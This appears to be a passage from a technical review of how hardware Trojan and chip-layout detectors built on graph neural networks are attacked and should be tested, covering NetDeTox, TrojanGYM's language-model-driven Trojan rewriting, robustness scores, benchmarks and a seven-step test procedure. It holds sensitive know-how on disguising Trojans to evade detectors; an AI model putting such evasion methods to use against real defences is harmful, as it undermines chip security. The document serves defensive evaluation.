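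Adversarial training would be the easiest defense to try. The attack on TrojanSAINT used a single rebuild with one of ten lists, so a defender could rebuild every training netlist with all ten and retrain. The tester would then need new lists, because success on the same ten would show only that the detector had learned those ten.

General defences for graph networks may not suit circuits. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some fail on graphs whose neighbouring nodes are dissimilar. One of these, GNNGuard, is designed to remove suspicious edges, but it removed nearly every edge in such graphs. Neighbouring gates in a netlist often differ in type, as when a NAND gate feeds an inverter, so a similar defence might delete the wiring that the detector needs.

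### How much area NetDeTox adds

A buyer might be able to recognise a disguised circuit by its size, because AttackGNN's altered circuits needed on average 62% to 83% more area than the originals, depending on the target. Wang and colleagues designed NetDeTox to avoid this increase by rewriting only selected parts of the netlist. It uses reinforcement learning to propose gates and a language model to plan the rewrite around them.

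NetDeTox met the success threshold in 23 of 24 cases against OMLA, 168 of 186 against GNN4IP and 141 of 144 against GNN-RE. Wang and colleagues ran it with six language models. The table shows the average of the added area they list for each circuit.

| Target | AttackGNN | NetDeTox, best language model | NetDeTox, worst language model | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-RE | 71% | 14% | 33% | 54.50% |
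| GNN4IP | 62% | 37% | 75% | 25.44% |
| OMLA | 83% | 41% | 65% | 41.04% |

For GNN4IP and OMLA, the reported reductions match the percentage-point gap between AttackGNN and NetDeTox with the best of its six models. With GPT-5, NetDeTox added more area than AttackGNN on the GNN4IP circuits, although GPT-5 was the best model against OMLA. An attacker can try all six models and keep the smallest circuit, so the attacker's best result is the one that matters to defenders.

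Wang and colleagues also state that 41.9% of the GNN4IP cases became smaller, but their table shows a smaller area in 47 of 186 cases, or 25%. The higher figure matches the share of circuits that at least one model shrank, 13 of 31. Nearly all the reductions were on the c880 circuits. A size check would therefore catch only some disguised circuits, and it requires knowing how large the block should be.

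A limit on queries would not help much either. NetDeTox needed an average of 9 to 121 queries, depending on the target and the language model. The reported savings imply that AttackGNN needed about 2,500. A vendor might notice thousands of queries about one design, but a dozen could easily come from an honest customer.

NetDeTox attacked only undefended graph networks. It showed that low-overhead disguises can fool them, but did not test how well a defended Trojan detector would resist such disguises.

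### TrojanGYM and the retrained detector

*TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacks a detector that its developers had just strengthened. A language model revises each Trojan using the detector's scores, with up to four attempts in all.

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, covers three designs, four types of Trojan and three language models, for a total of 36 cases. The detector missed 10 Trojans (28%) after one attempt, 17 after two and 22 (61%) after three, and the fourth attempt added none. Without feedback, the measured evasion rate would have been less than half as high. In nine of the 14 cases where the attack failed, the language model never produced code that compiled. The detector stopped only the other five, so a model that writes better Verilog might well evade it more often.

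The widely quoted 83.33% success rate is the share of combinations of design and Trojan type, 10 of 12, in which at least one of the three models evaded the detector. That is a fair measure for an attacker with access to all three models, but it is not comparable with the success rate of a single attack.

Sreekumar and colleagues later revised the paper, adding a fourth language model, a RISC-V processor, and a testbench to check that each design still does its ordinary job. Across the resulting 64 cases, the evasion rate was 12.5% at the first attempt and 36% after four. The best single model reached 68.75%, or 11 of 16. The overall rate may be lower than before because some of the earlier successes were broken circuits, although the designs and models also changed.

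Passing the testbench does not show that the Trojan still works, because a good Trojan stays inactive during ordinary tests. In one case from the first version, the design that evaded the detector had data-flow connections that matched the clean design's to two decimal places. The language model may have dropped the Trojan, or the detector's parser may have missed it. The previous attempt's connections also matched the clean design's, but the detector flagged it, so that flag may have been a false alarm.

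Sreekumar and colleagues did not test whether retraining on TrojanGYM's output helps. They trained their improved detector, Robust-GNN4TJ, on 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected versions made with GHOST, an earlier Trojan-writing tool. A single network trained on all of them found none of the 14 GHOST designs in the test. Four networks, each trained on one type of Trojan, together found seven. If designs with the type that subtly changes existing logic are excluded, the four networks found six of ten. The abstract presents this 60% as a result on TrojanGYM's designs, but the results table lists designs made with GHOST.

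The combined detector flags a design if any of the four networks does, which adds false alarms, but the paper also gives no false-alarm rate. A proper test would retrain the detector on some of the Trojans that evaded it, run the attack again on the retrained detector, and count false alarms on clean designs it had not seen.

### Scores that predict fragility

Attacks take time to build, so a buyer might prefer to measure how sensitive a model is. Karn, Knechtel and Sinanoglu (2026), in *Black-Box Robustness Probing of Graph Neural Networks for VLSI Circuit Netlists*, propose doing this using only a model's inputs and outputs. Three of their measures are:

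- The local Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in the output per unit of change in the input, near a given input.
- The margin M, the score of the predicted class minus the next highest score.
- The robustness radius ρ, the size of the smallest change that alters the prediction.

If every score changes by at most L per unit of input change, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2L per unit. The prediction is therefore safe within a distance of M/(2L), so a robust model should have a low L, a large M and a large ρ.

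Karn and colleagues compared these measures with the share of predictions that changed when they altered the inputs with projected gradient descent. The table gives their results for Trojan detection by three networks: their own, HW2VEC (a published tool for learning from circuit graphs) and TrojanSAINT.

| Network | What it classifies | L | M | ρ | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
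| Their own | Single gates | 1.45 | 7.6 | 20 | 84% |
| HW2VEC | Single gates | 1.47 | 6.5 | 20 | 46.5% |
| TrojanSAINT | Single gates | 3.96 | 20.3 | 20 | 72% |
| Their own | Whole circuits | 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0 | 29% |
| HW2VEC | Whole circuits | 0.0001 | 0.33 | 0 | 79% |
| TrojanSAINT | Whole circuits | 0.0001 | 0.54 | 0 | 93% |

The robustness measures are poor predictors of how many predictions change under attack. Karn and colleagues class a radius above 0.5 as robust, yet their network had a radius of 20 for single gates and changed 84% of its predictions under an attack limited to a distance of 5. These results are incompatible if 20 is the true minimum distance needed to change a prediction, so it is probably just the largest distance they searched.

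The Lipschitz constant, L, is no better a guide to robustness. For whole circuits, L is the same very low value for all three networks, but the share of changed predictions ranges from 29% to 93%. For TrojanSAINT, M/(2L) gives a safe distance of about 2,700, while the measured radius is zero. One possible explanation is that L describes only the immediate surroundings of an input, where the output may be almost flat.

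Karn and colleagues also tested five networks that identify gate types. The network with the smallest margin and radius, supposedly the most fragile, changed the fewest predictions. The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend different measures for different tasks. On this evidence, a buyer should not choose a detector by any of these measures without also testing it against attacks.

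The attack was unrealistic because it altered the numbers that describe each gate rather than the circuit itself. The whole-circuit test used only 14 graphs, so each changed prediction shifts the result by about seven percentage points.

Spectral methods look for the sensitive parts of a circuit instead of giving one score for the whole model. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *CirSTAG*, compare distances between circuit elements before and after a graph network processes them:

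δ(p, q) = d_out(p, q) / d_in(p, q)

Here d_in is the distance between elements p and q in a graph built from the inputs, and d_out is their distance in a graph built from the network's outputs. A high ratio means the network gives very different outputs for two similar elements, so a small change near them could have a large effect.

*SAGMAN* (2024), a closely related method for graph networks in general, uses effective resistance as the distance. It treats the graph as a network of resistors, in which two nodes are close if many short paths connect them. It finds the most distorted directions from the eigenvectors of matrices that describe the two graphs. Each node's score is its average distance from its neighbours along these directions and serves as a substitute for a local Lipschitz constant.

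Cheng and colleagues tested *CirSTAG* on timing prediction and report that it accurately estimated how stable each circuit element was when design parameters varied. They did not consider an attacker. A tester could use these scores to decide where to try legal changes first, but a score that indicates stability would not prove that a region is safe. The scores would be equally useful to an attacker who could compute them.

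### Small and unrepresentative benchmarks

Even a test with a strong attack shows little about a defense if the test circuits are unlike real ones. Industrial chips often contain hundreds of thousands to millions of nets, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026), while public benchmarks are much smaller and hand-made. The Trust-HUB netlists in the R-HTDetector study would together make up only a fraction of such a chip.

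The Trojans are also too similar to one another. Sreekumar and colleagues argue that detectors trained on Trust-HUB overfit to a narrow set of triggers and payloads (the parts that do the harm). The original GNN4TJ learned from only 23 designs. Karn and colleagues built a larger dataset by inserting three Trust-HUB Trojans into many circuits, and their network classified single gates with 100% accuracy. It had probably learned to recognise those three Trojans, so its accuracy is little evidence that it would detect a different one.

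Language models can write more varied Trojans, but the resulting benchmarks have problems too. GHOST reports that a graph-network detector found none of its Trojans. According to Sreekumar and colleagues, SilentBite, another tool, reports a much higher detection rate on the same designs, also with a graph network, but does not explain what was improved. Nobody can tell which figure to trust without the detector's code and settings.

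Small tests also give imprecise estimates of how many Trojans a detector misses. A detector that finds all 14 Trojans in a test could still miss up to 19% of similar Trojans, at 95% confidence. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to find about 300 Trojans without a miss. Those Trojans would also have to be independent, unlike the seven versions of RS232 in the R-HTDetector study.

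### A test procedure

A company can avoid most of these problems by testing a defended model in the following order.

1. Fix the legal changes first, and have a program check every altered design against them. Karn and colleagues skipped this step when they altered features instead of circuits. Mistakes are easy to make here: a bug in the first version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's stated limit.

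2. Confirm the true label of every altered input with an exact tool. This means simulation for hotspots, routing for congestion and an equivalence proof for a rewritten netlist. For a newly written Trojan, the tester should also supply the trigger and check that the harm occurs. Yang and colleagues reported no such check for their group gradient attack on hotspot detectors.

3. Attack the complete defended system, including any filters or votes. The R-HTDetector study, which describes its attacker in two conflicting ways, probably aimed its attacks only at the undefended detector. It helps if the attackers are not the people who built the defence. Knechtel, Eslami and Pagliarini (2025), in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, describe a community contest of this kind, in which some teams protected chip layouts and others tried to insert Trojans.

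4. Use at least one attack that played no part in training. Liu and colleagues retrained their hotspot detector on clips from one search and tested it with the same search. The 2026 study of planted instructions found that adversarial training stays brittle when its examples cover too few strategies. The extra attack should also be recent. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, found that the newest of the five most common test attacks dated from 2021.

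5. Vary the attacker's budget, such as the number of added bars or replaced gates. Hasegawa and colleagues always allowed five gate replacements, so their results do not show what a sixth would do. The success rate should never fall as the budget grows, because the attacker can leave the extra budget unused. Karn and colleagues did vary the budget, and their whole-circuit detector changed 29% of its predictions at a limit of 0.3 but only 21% at a limit of 20. With 14 graphs, that is a difference of one, but it still means that the search missed a change it could have made.

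6. Train the model several times from different random starts, attack each version, and report the range. *Bias Busters* reports only one training run per setting.

7. Report clean accuracy and false alarms at the threshold that engineers will use, with the number of inputs behind every percentage. Pan and colleagues gave no false-alarm rate for their hotspot detectors. Raw counts would also have shown which of their conflicting figures for adversarial training was right.

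Testing a hotspot detector this way takes a manageable amount of computing. Suppose a company trains five versions of the detector and attacks 500 clips on each. At the speed that Liu and colleagues measured on their twice-retrained network, the white-box attack would take about 16 hours on one desktop computer. The black-box search would take about ten days at its original speed, or three days with 150 clips per version. One run at the largest budget also gives the results for every smaller budget, because both searches add bars one at a time and the program can record the result after each.
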